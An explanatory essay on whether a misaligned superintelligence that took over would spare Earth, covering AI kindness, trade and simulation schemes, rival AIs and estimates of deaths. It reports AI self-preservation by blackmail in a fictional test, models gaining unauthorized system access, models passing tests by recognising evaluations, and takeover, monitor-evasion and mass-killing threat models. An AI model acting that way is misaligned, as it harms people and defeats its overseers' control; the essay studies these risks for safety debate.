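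Christiano partly answers this with a list of things for which people would give up a trillionth of their resources ($100 a year). One item is respect for gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. Governments spend far more than $100 a year on looking after temples to the Greek gods, but they do it because the temples are beautiful and old, not out of respect for the gods. An AI that looked after humanity for similar reasons might keep only a few good specimens.

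Christiano at first took Habryka to be predicting that humans would also destroy existing beings if they thought about it for long enough. He doubted that people would lose 99% of their kindness by thinking longer. Even a 99% loss wouldn't doom Earth by itself, since 1% of a millionth is still ten billionths. Greenblatt also found the prediction implausible. He could imagine agreeing, after reflection, that copies of himself should end so that something better could use the resources, but he would still want to keep alive the people who hadn't agreed.

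### Training that continues as the AI gets smarter

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were intelligent enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them. If selection had continued for long after that, humans might have lost their kindness while remaining intelligent. Developers do keep training AIs as they become more capable, which could have this effect on them.

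He doubts that this makes much difference unless kindness is a disadvantage in training. But he agrees that an AI trained long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability will eventually stop being kind.

His point that a trillionth is too small to select against may help less here than it seems to. In training, an AI does tasks rather than dividing up the universe, and in some of those tasks it can score higher by ignoring someone's interests. Suppose this happens in a thousand tasks out of a million. Each of the thousand rewards the AI for caring less, by an amount that depends on what was at stake in the task, not on how many galaxies the AI would later give away. The AI might learn a narrow exception for tasks of that sort, or it might come to care less in general.

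Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had turned off some safeguards for the tests, and a contractor's mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The company blamed its own security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An AI with that fault might have some concern for people and still boil the oceans if someone asked it for more computers.

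### What present models do

Today's AIs first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, so they learn a great deal about how people treat one another. Anthropic then trains its models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the character it wants them to have. The company says it uses words like "virtue" there because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, having learned from so much human text. It also admits that Claude may not always live up to the document.

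An AI that learns from people can learn bad behaviour as well as kindness. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why earlier Claude models would blackmail people in a fictional test. In the test, an AI learns from a company's email that an employee is having an affair and is about to have the AI wiped. The researchers concluded that the safety training, which was mostly ordinary chats, had left gaps. In unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how AIs behave, probably including a lot of science fiction. It behaved even worse in a related test when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

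Training the model on thousands of examples in which the AI resisted similar temptations reduced bad behaviour across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and about three times as much of this material reduced it to 1%.

Another kind of training worked as well with a small fraction of the text. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader check of its behaviour, whereas training directly on the temptations had mostly improved how the model handled those temptations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later training by reward.

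These results support Christiano's side. An AI that lets someone wipe it when it could have blackmailed him gives up everything it was working on, a much bigger sacrifice than a billionth of its resources. If the same motive guided a superintelligence, people would have little reason to fear for Earth.

But the model may only have been passing a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic evaluated its Sonnet 4.5 model, misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognizing evaluations. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% result was not evidence that the model had any concern for people, although a model that behaves well about 92% of the time in these conditions may still have some.

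In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is fairly positive about current models but very worried about later ones. He says that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would want after long reflection is a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. If he is right, at least one AI already has values that might hold up under the kind of reflection Habryka worries about.

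One worry is that an AI's good values may not carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow settings. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers may find it harder to see why a model behaved well.

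This doesn't contradict the results on blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over from giving advice in a chat to handling a company's email, and some didn't. Deciding what to do with a planet is much further from chat advice, and nobody can test whether training would carry over that far. Even on the tests people can run, an AI that passed a thousand without a failure could still fail about one time in 300.

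### The AIs that would take over

Evidence from well-behaved models is also limited here because the question is about AIs that have taken over, and those are unlikely to be the best-behaved.

Suppose that out of 100 superintelligences people might build, 90 would care about humans so much that they would never take over. The other ten would take over, but five of those would care just enough to spare Earth. In total, 95 of the 100 would care enough to spare Earth. But if a takeover happens, one of the ten is responsible, so Earth has only an even chance of being spared.

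A takeover wouldn't prove that an AI had no concern for people, since an AI willing to give them a billionth of everything would still want the rest. Whether it had any concern would depend largely on how its training had gone wrong. If it had learned only to act kindly while people could check, it might have no concern for them once they couldn't. If it had learned to care about people but to want other things far more, it might still care about them after the takeover, when sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of its resources.

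## Whether trade, aliens or simulations would give an AI a reason to spare Earth

An AI with no concern for people might still spare Earth if someone gave it enough in return. If preserving the planet takes a billionth of the resources the AI could reach, receiving two billionths in exchange would leave it better off. A trading partner would not have to be very rich or very generous to offer that much. But it is hard to find a partner that could deliver the resources and that the AI would expect to do so.

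### Paying with work

People might try to pay for Earth themselves, by working for the AI. Economists have long known that a country can gain by trading with a partner that is worse at making everything, a result called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay illustrates it with two imaginary countries:

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
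| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work (18 for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns), and Sylvania needs 50 (30 and 20). With trade, Freedonia could make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania could make 45 hot dogs, and they could swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both would still get what they wanted, but Freedonia would work 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

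This works because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. If they trade at any rate between the two, such as two buns per hot dog, both gain.

Humans may always have something to sell to a superintelligence, but the theorem doesn't show that they could live on what they earned. It also assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Trade saves Freedonia one of its 26 hours of work. If seizing Sylvania's fields would cut Freedonia's working time by a tenth, it would save 2.6 hours, so a Freedonia that could conquer its neighbour easily and had no scruples would do better by taking the land.

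An AI could make the same comparison for each person. Growing one person's food takes 10 kilowatts of sunlight, which solar panels with 20% efficiency would turn into 2 kilowatts of electricity. That would be enough to run 100 artificial minds if the AI's computers used as little power as human brains. The AI would profit from feeding the person only if that person's work was worth more than the work of all 100 minds.

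After cars and tractors replaced horses, the animals could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. In the 1910s about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and farmers found other uses for it as the animals disappeared. Yudkowsky also points to the Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Soares's argument about cows in *But why would the AI kill us?* applies to trading partners too, since a capable enough AI could rebuild them into better ones.

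People have more to offer before a takeover, when an AI may still need their computers, electricity or permission. They could help it in exchange for a promise to leave Earth alone. But *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep such a promise, since nobody could punish it for breaking it. For a trade to protect Earth, the AI would have to be trading with someone whose resources it couldn't take by force.

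### Selling humans to aliens

An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who wanted humans, out of kindness or curiosity. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. Aliens as powerful as the AI could bargain with it much more effectively than humans could.

In the forum post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Dávid Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, because if such civilizations were more common, one would already have reached Earth. If an AI and aliens at that distance set out towards each other now at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years.

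An AI that wanted something to sell by then would not need to keep Earth. If a detailed brain scan took up 10¹⁸ bytes, and the AI stored the scans as densely as DNA can hold information, the records of eight billion people would weigh about 20 tonnes. It could scan everyone, use the planet and take the records with it. A buyer who would pay only for living people on an undamaged Earth could give the AI a reason to keep it, but the AI would have to expect such a buyer 50 million years in advance. A single star might be a large profit on the records, but the price of an intact Earth would be a billionth of the reachable universe, or about 17 galaxies.

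Aliens would also give the AI more reason to hurry. If they were expanding towards it from every side, a year's delay would let them take about three parts in 100 million of the space it could otherwise have had. That is over 150 times the share it would lose in a year to the expansion of the universe alone.

Trade gives more reason to hope that an AI would preserve human minds than that it would spare Earth. But Soares expects many entities to bid for copies of those minds, few of them friendly to humans, so he thinks anyone who survived this way would have a strange future.

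### Simulating AIs that think they have won

Matolcsi proposes a buyer who would pay specifically for people to go on living on Earth: the descendants of a humanity that had solved the alignment problem. The idea has a history. Rolf Nelson suggested a version on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it under the name "anthropic capture". Matolcsi's version works as follows:

1. A successful civilization builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe.
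2. It uses a small share of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build superintelligent AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If computers can't manage this, the civilization can use real planets under a sky of fake stars.
3. In some of these societies, a misaligned AI takes over. The civilization watches to see whether it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves people unharmed, and then rewrites itself so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years.
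4. If the AI does all this, the civilization reveals itself and gives the AI ten planets in the real universe. If not, the civilization stops it, and the AI gets at best a computer to run on.
5. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it spares its makers too.

The order of events in step 3 matters because a real AI that had spent a million years settling galaxies could be fairly sure that nobody was simulating all of them. The AI therefore has to commit to sparing Earth early, before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, and can take the rest of the universe afterward.

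Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving people alone, minus a deduction for anyone killed in the takeover, but only two for keeping everyone as uploads. His offer therefore gives the AI a reason to prefer living people to records of them, which most alien buyers we can imagine would not.

### The sum

Let p be the probability, by the AI's own estimate, that it is in such a simulation. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p:

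expected gain = 10p − (1 − p) planets

At even odds the AI expects to gain 4.5 planets, and it comes out ahead whenever p is above one in eleven.

But an AI that spares Earth loses far more than one planet, because of the delay. Matolcsi acknowledges this and suggests offering up to a ten-millionth of the winners' resources to an AI that minds delay. If sparing Earth means losing a billionth of its resources, the offer is a hundred times the loss, and the AI should accept if it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that it is in a simulation.

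For an AI that only wants as many planets as possible, whether to spare Earth depends on the total number of planets the winners offer in return. Running more simulations raises p, but gives such an AI no more reason to spare Earth unless that total also rises. Imagine 100 worlds, of which humanity wins in one and an AI wins in 99. If the winners run 1,000 simulations and promise ten planets in each, a policy of sparing Earth loses AIs 99 planets in the worlds they rule and gains them 10,000 in the world they don't. If the winners ran a million simulations but gave only 50 planets in total, nearly every AI in this position would be in a simulation, but sparing Earth would still be a bad policy, because AIs would give up 99 planets to gain 50.

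So the proposal depends on whether the winners are rich enough. If q is the share of worlds in which they win, and c is the share of its resources an AI gives up to spare Earth, they must hand over at least c × (1 − q)/q of what they own. The table uses one billionth for c and, for comparison, the value of c for a month's delay without aliens.

| Share of worlds with a friendly winner | Payment needed if Earth costs a billionth | Payment needed if Earth costs a month |
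|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | A billionth | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 in 100 | A ten-millionth | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in a million | A thousandth | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in a billion | Everything | 1.5% |

Soares made the point about the number of simulations in the comments on Matolcsi's post, and Matolcsi accepted it for AIs that maximize expected value. Matolcsi would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might not reason so strictly and might be swayed by a high probability of being in a simulation. The extra simulations would use few resources compared with the rewards.

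### Are there enough winners?

Soares had already written an essay against hopes of this kind. Much of it is about weaker schemes, such as asking the AI for half the universe and giving it some of that half in return, but some of his objections apply here too.

His main argument is that the winners may be too rare. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which reality keeps splitting into branches where chance events turn out differently. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance of surviving because they don't know how hard alignment is, but that doesn't mean humanity survives in 20% of the branches that split off from now on. If alignment is far beyond present-day humanity, humanity may fail in nearly all of them.

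Soares gives the example of a civilization that would need 75 lucky quantum coin tosses to survive. The surviving branches would make up only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total, so even with everything they owned, they couldn't buy a single star for the branches that lost. By the same arithmetic, if sparing Earth takes a billionth of the available resources, needing 30 lucky tosses would be enough to prevent the survivors from buying its safety.

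Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that chance must matter more than that, or Soares would have little reason to work on AI safety. Greenblatt supposed that Soares's existence lowers the risk of a takeover by one part in ten billion. Quantum events 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like him was born, so luck must make the difference in at least that share of branches. This is a good argument against 75 coin tosses, but it doesn't show that Earth would be spared. If the winners hold only one part in ten billion, they would need ten times everything they own to make up for a loss of a billionth. Making up for a month's delay would take 15% of what they own.

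The argument therefore needs winners whose history split from ours earlier, or who were never human. Soares agrees that survivors are much more common among histories that split from ours 50 years ago, because different people would have been born. But those survivors would be near strangers to us and would have a great many other doomed worlds to help.

### An insurance pool

Greenblatt answers that civilizations could insure one another. Suppose three civilizations each have an independent 50% chance of losing to their own AI. They agree that any winner will give up to a thousandth of its resources to the AIs that beat the others, in exchange for sparing them. Each civilization then dies only if all three lose, so its risk falls from 50% to 12.5%. If sparing an Earth-like planet takes a billionth of a winner's resources, a single winner could offer 500,000 times what is needed to save the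 other two.

Soares objected that competent aliens could see that humanity was a bad risk and leave it out of any insurance deal, just as nobody wants to share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who has a tumour "the size of a grapefruit" in his throat. Greenblatt replied that people would gladly join such a policy at the age of ten, before anyone knew who would smoke. He argued that civilizations should likewise honour the deal they would have made before learning how competent they were.

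Decision theorists have not settled whether a superintelligence or an alien would consider itself bound by a deal it never made. The pool also depends heavily on the three planets' failures being independent. If alignment is so hard that all three fail together, the risk stays at 50%.

After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares later conceded that the share of aliens who would pay out of obligation was "not vanishingly small", but he thought the simulations were an unnecessary complication. A rich civilization could openly buy an AI's makers from it for one star and give them another, instead of hiding and paying the AI two stars to give them one. He still considered this a sale to aliens, and thought most buyers would probably act because they wanted to rather than because of a contract.

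### Which AI to pay, and for what

Another objection was that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors can't easily find out which kind of AI killed people in other worlds.

Not knowing which goal a misaligned AI would have matters less than it seems. Suppose misaligned AIs have a thousand equally likely goals. If the winners pick a goal to serve at random, they make paperclips for the AI that wants them in only one winning world in a thousand. But such AIs also rule only one losing world in a thousand, so the two fractions cancel. The winners have to guess roughly how common each goal is, which they could do by simulating how AIs come about. Soares had argued that this would be too difficult for them, but he withdrew that point too.

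The AI also has to believe that simulators would reward it for kindness to humans, when others might reward it for something unrelated, such as making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks a civilization descended from humans is by far the most likely to simulate this moment in human history. A misaligned AI that had taken over could also run simulations, and reward copies of its younger self for ignoring human wishes. He doubts it would offer a larger reward than humanity would, because people will give up ten planets to save one they love, and an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to make that trade.

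One commenter said that if the argument works, humans should immediately stop mistreating crows, in case a civilization descended from crows is running the simulation. Matolcsi answered that no crow has worried that primates would wipe out its family and hoped that crows in a luckier world would give something up to prevent it. Some people do have that fear about AI, and those who survived in a luckier world would remember it.

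### Would the winners really pay?

Even if humanity remembers the danger it faced, it may not make this trade once it is safe. It could use the planets to create more happy lives, and a strict utilitarian would prefer that to giving up ten planets to save one Earth. Soares suspects that the surviving humans would find better uses for the resources.

Not everyone would have to agree. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay, with aliens nearby, would lose at most one part in 100 million of the universe. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, the shares of 80 people would make up for that. The loss is actually about three times as large for aliens at the distance he assumes, but 240 people is still not many. These numbers apply if humanity wins about half the time. If it wins in one world in a hundred, it would take about 24,000 donors.

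Matolcsi promised to contribute if he lives to see such a future and nobody has found a serious flaw in the plan. A commenter compared this to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, which the adult then ignores. Matolcsi replied that he was asking for only a hundred-millionth of the money, or one cent out of a million dollars. That makes the promise much easier to keep, though the commenter doubted that future people would feel they owed their former selves even that much.

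### Trade without contact

The proposal is a form of acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on what it predicts the other would do in return. Humans would give up a little for the AI in worlds where they win, and the AI would do the same for humans in worlds where it wins. Both have a reason to do this if each would stop helping an opponent that didn't help in return, and both can predict this.

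Christiano finds such reasons quite strong when the stakes are as small as a billionth. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* he points out that humans would give up much more than that to survive, and mentions simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have won. He adds that evidential cooperation in large worlds, a related idea that an agent that helps others has evidence that similar agents far away are doing the same, would alone make an AI care a tiny bit about what other civilizations value. Soares replied that evidential cooperation had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

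Greenblatt is also hopeful. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists compensation from aliens and acausal trade among the reasons an AI might keep humans alive, and notes that there would still be hope if most potential benefactors refused. In the discussion with Soares, he suggested that evolved species might control 1% of all resources everywhere and use a millonth of that to save others. That would be one part in 100 million of all resources, ten times what is needed if sparing Earth takes a billionth. If evolved species controlled only a thousandth of 1%, the same generosity would provide only a hundredth of what is needed.

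Much of the disagreement is therefore over how common and how generous the winners are. Christiano and Greenblatt expect enough kind and powerful civilizations to exist somewhere. Soares expects failures to cluster and other trading partners to offer the AI more. Both hopeful accounts also require the AI to care about what happens in places it will never see. An AI that wanted paperclips only in its own galaxy would gain nothing from a paperclip in another universe, though it might still worry about being in a simulation.

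Greenblatt himself pointed out a weakness in the timing of the trade. An AI would sacrifice the most by sparing people during and just after a takeover, when it is still new and perhaps not very good at predicting distant civilizations. If it can't predict them, what they would offer in return can't influence it. By the time it understands why the trade is worthwhile, it may already have boiled the oceans. Matolcsi admits that the AI might also dismiss the whole idea and refuse to give up Earth for the sake of simulators it can't see.

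### Letters to future AIs

A few people have tried to improve humanity's odds by writing to a future AI. Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to humanity's survival, addressed an open letter to any such AI, giving practical reasons why exterminating humans would not be in its interest. Matolcsi says he published his proposal mainly so that an AI would find it and have evidence that some humans really intended to keep their side of the bargain. He asked readers who agreed to leave similar promises in the comments.

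Such letters take little effort to write, and AIs that learn from internet text will probably read them. But because they take so little effort, they are limited evidence that people will keep their promises. A superintelligence would already know that frightened people make promises, and it would be more interested in what people do later, when they are safe and wealthy. A letter might still help a young AI think of simulators before it had done much damage, if it would otherwise have thought of them too late.

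## Threats, rivals and the overall odds

An AI that spared Earth could lose resources and time, and it might also put itself in danger. People might fight back or build a competitor, and rival AIs might benefit from any delay.

### People who could build another AI

Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a match for the first even if humans alone might not be. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to take people apart than to catch every attempt to build a rival while people tried to outwit its monitors. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on their book's website, that even an AI with limited wants might worry about a rival, since it could compete for the few star systems the first AI needed.

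The researcher Carl Shulman replied under Soares's post that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human. He argued that running them would take little compared with keeping the humans alive, and even less compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources. If each of eight billion people had five police, and each of the police ran on 20 watts, like a human brain, they would use 800 gigawatts in total. That is as much as the people's own bodies use, and about a five-hundredth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. If each needed a hundred times as much power as a brain, the total would still be only a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

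Shulman's reply is weaker for an AI that has only just taken over. The 800 gigawatts would be about 4% of the power humanity uses now, and the guards that use more power would need four times humanity's total. But the AI would have simpler options at that stage. It could seize the advanced chips and large data centers needed to build a rival superintelligence. One commenter suggested that it could destroy human technology instead of killing everyone, because eight billion people without technology would not build a rival any time soon. The commenter admitted that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains. Seizing the chip factories would do much less harm.

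No precaution would remove the danger completely, and even a small remaining risk could matter more to the AI than Earth's resources. If leaving people alive gave it a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, its expected loss would be a millionth of what it could reach, a thousand times the billionth it might lose by preserving the planet. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He is probably right about an AI with a Dyson swarm. Soares's argument is stronger before that stage, when the AI would have fewer resources for guarding against people and more reason to fear them.

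### Killing to win

An AI might kill people during the takeover even if it would spare them afterwards. If it has a 90% chance of success without killing anyone and a 91% chance if it first kills most of humanity, the killing would gain it, on average, 1% of everything it could ever reach. That is ten million times the one-billionth share it might later give up to spare Earth. Greenblatt therefore expects that a very weak motive to keep humans alive would prevent few deaths at this stage, though a strong one could prevent many.

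Weaker AIs may be more likely than a superintelligence to kill people. Christiano suggests that they might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. They might also have no reliable way to make people harmless except by killing them. An AI far more capable than humanity could be almost certain of winning whether or not it killed people, so it would gain very little from killing them.

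In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt compared a takeover to a human coup. Coups usually kill few people, and their leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed. Several commenters thought the comparison failed, because coup leaders want a population to rule or fear that other countries will stop trading with them. An AI with enough robots would not need people to rule or trade with. It would still face missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so killing nearly everyone might simplify the rest of its plan.

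Greenblatt's better argument is that if an AI is gaining influence, an early massacre could provoke a much stronger response, and by the time the AI could kill everyone safely, it might no longer need to. His example is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which AIs gradually gain control and eventually kill most people, although by then the killing hardly affects their chances of success. He also asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. An AI might want to keep human allies for a while.

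This argument assumes the AI can wait. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of small forum polls from December 2025, notes that companies usually replace their models fairly soon. A model that expected to be shut down within a year might try to take over even with poor odds, and might use violence or blackmail because it had no time for anything subtler. An AI that had escaped and could improve itself in secret would have less reason to hurry.

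Failed attempts could kill many people too. Greenblatt expects more deaths if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, since mass killing might help one of them even if it would hurt the others. If ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of being helped by mass killing, there would be about a 40% chance that it would help at least one.

### When AIs race one another

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by delaying their growth a few days, but an AI that delayed alone could lose a large share of the universe to its rivals.

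Suppose two AIs, A and B, have industries of equal size. Each could protect Earth by growing more carefully, which would set its industry back by one doubling. Either could ruin the planet on its own. They will later divide everything in reach in proportion to the size of their industries, so an AI one doubling behind gets a third and its rival two-thirds. Each also values an intact Earth as much as a thousandth of everything in reach. That is a million times the minimum value that would lead a lone AI to spare Earth if doing so took a billionth of everything in reach.

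The table shows how much each outcome is worth to them, with one point for each 1% of everything in reach and 0.1 points for an intact Earth.

| | B protects Earth | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A protects Earth | A 50.1, B 50.1 | A 33.3, B 66.7 |
| A does not | A 66.7, B 33.3 | A 50, B 50 |

If B protects Earth, A gets 66.7 points by racing and 50.1 by protecting Earth too. If B races, A gets 50 points by racing too and only 33.3 by protecting Earth. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 50 points each, although each would have got 50.1 if both had protected Earth. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

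The delay itself hardly matters here. If the doubling took a month and both AIs were careful, they would together lose about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything in reach, far too little to show in the table. Even if A trusted B to protect Earth, A would do the same only if Earth were worth more than 16.7 points to it, or a sixth of everything.

Faster growth would reduce what a lone AI loses by sparing Earth, but it wouldn't help in a race between AIs, because an AI that falls one doubling behind is half its rival's size however long a doubling takes.

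The two AIs could escape the dilemma with an enforceable agreement. If A could inspect B's factories and would start racing as soon as B did, B would gain much less by cheating. An AI that cared about people could even compensate an indifferent rival for slowing down with it. The rival would lose so little from a shared delay that a tiny amount of compensation would be enough.

Cooperation between AIs would help humans only if at least one of them wanted to spare people. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that AIs might agree to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compared them to colonial powers, which constantly fought one another but still colonized other peoples. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, races between AIs are less of a danger, but people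 would depend entirely on what that one AI wanted.

### Wanting something in particular

An AI might also want something done with Earth or people in particular, and having other galaxies wouldn't satisfy that desire. Christiano's examples include an AI that wants to turn this planet into a giant data center and one that doesn't like humans very much. Greenblatt notes that AIs learn a great deal about people in training and could develop strange desires about them, such as wanting to rewire everyone's brain to approve of the AI.

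Greenblatt doubts that this will cause many of the deaths, because an AI that thought carefully about its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the people now alive. He also mentions that if aliens or other AIs would give up resources to save humans, someone might threaten humans to extort more from them.

Levin questions whether the AI would be thinking carefully. He argues that when current AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A superintelligence that did the same might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. Current failures are limited evidence about an AI capable of taking over, but such an AI might never work out how little it would lose by sparing people.

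### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Estimating the overall odds requires judging how likely each of these causes of death is and combining the judgments. Greenblatt did this in 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. All his figures assume that a takeover has happened, and he counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

He begins with deaths from industry:

1. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%. The motive could be their own concern or payment from someone else.
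2. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because of impatience, a race between AIs or plain neglect. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%, for a motive that exists and works.
3. He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The result rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%.
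4. The other 28% is the chance that no motive saves people. Some AIs might not want fast industrial growth anyway, so he reduces it to 25%.

In that 25% of cases, industry kills a large fraction of humanity. Greenblatt guesses that it kills everyone in 15% of all cases, which are included in the 25%. To estimate the average share of people killed, he adds 15 percentage points for extinction, about 7 for the other cases with many deaths, and about 7 for cases with fewer deaths. The total is 29%, which he rounds to 30%.

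If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. For AIs that want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, he gives an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

Adding 15%, 5% and 4% gives 24%, close to his overall figure of about 25% for extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points. The average share of people killed is therefore about 50%.

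He doesn't show how he gets the 35%, but multiplying the chances of surviving each danger gives almost the same total:

share of people who survive = 0.71 × 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 0.50

The three numbers are the shares of people who survive industry, the takeover and AIs with harmful wants. The last one assumes that such AIs kill three-quarters of people when they kill many but not all. The same method gives humanity a 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78%, chance of avoiding extinction. The resulting 22% to 23% chance of extinction is slightly lower than Greenblatt's figure, which adds the risks and so counts some worlds twice. Multiplying treats the dangers as independent, but they may not be, because an AI with a strong motive to protect people would be less likely to kill them at every stage.

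### Changing one number at a time

The table changes one judgment in each row and keeps the rest of Greenblatt's figures and proportions as they were.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 50% |
| Small motive has a 50% chance, not 85% | 37% | 65% |
| Small motive has a 10% chance | 54% | 82% |
| Small motives are always enough | 16% | 44% |
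| Takeover is twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |
| Takeover kills 5% of people, with a 1% chance of extinction | 19% | 37% |
| Harmful wants are twice as likely | 26% | 54% |
| Industry kills nobody | 9% | 30% |

The chance of extinction depends most on whether AIs have a small motive to keep people alive, but the violence of the takeover matters about as much for the number of deaths. Doubling that violence raises the average share of people killed slightly more than cutting the chance of a small motive from 85% to 50% does.

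The last row shows the best result the size of space could produce on these figures. Even if sparing people took no resources, and every AI therefore let them live through its industrial growth, an average of 30% would still die. Plenty of room elsewhere doesn't make a takeover less violent or stop an AI from wanting something harmful.

Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. In the forum discussion, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would motivate them to spend that much, if they cared about distant trading partners and nobody offered them more for a different outcome. If the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are linked, since evidence that kindness is rare would lower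 both estimates. If AIs cared about humans only in worlds where trade would have saved people anyway, the chance would be 75%.

He also raised his estimated chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and that it would cause something like extinction to about 25%. With his other numbers unchanged, the overall chance of extinction would be about 32%, and on average 57% of people would die.

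### Why other people's numbers differ

Christiano gives a rough 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, while Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of people killed. If a takeover killed three billion people half the time and nobody otherwise, Christiano's estimate would be right, but the average share killed would be only 19%.

Soares's tentative figure of about 90% is for something narrower still, the chance that an AI would lack the right kind of concern for people. Someone who also expected little help from trade might put the chance of any small motive to spare people at about 10%. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put it at 10% to 15% at most, nearly all of it from trade with aliens. At 10%, Greenblatt's method gives a 54% chance of extinction. That rises to 84% if industry kills everyone whenever it kills a large fraction of people, as Soares would probably expect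 from an indifferent AI.

Part of the remaining gap comes from different definitions of death. Soares says an AI that replaced humanity with an improved imitation would have killed us. Greenblatt would also count drastic changes that people hadn't agreed to, but he doesn't count every upload. Soares allows that people might have a small future in an alien zoo, on an asteroid turned into a computer or, with luck, around a star of their own.

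In 2026 Levin estimated that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He expects it to kill either few people or nearly everyone, because the systems that protect people tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

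Levin's 89% also seems to depend on what he counts as a takeover. Across all futures, he gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a few people surviving as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the average death toll across the first two groups is 33/37, or 89%. This leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If those made up 13 of the 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 66%.

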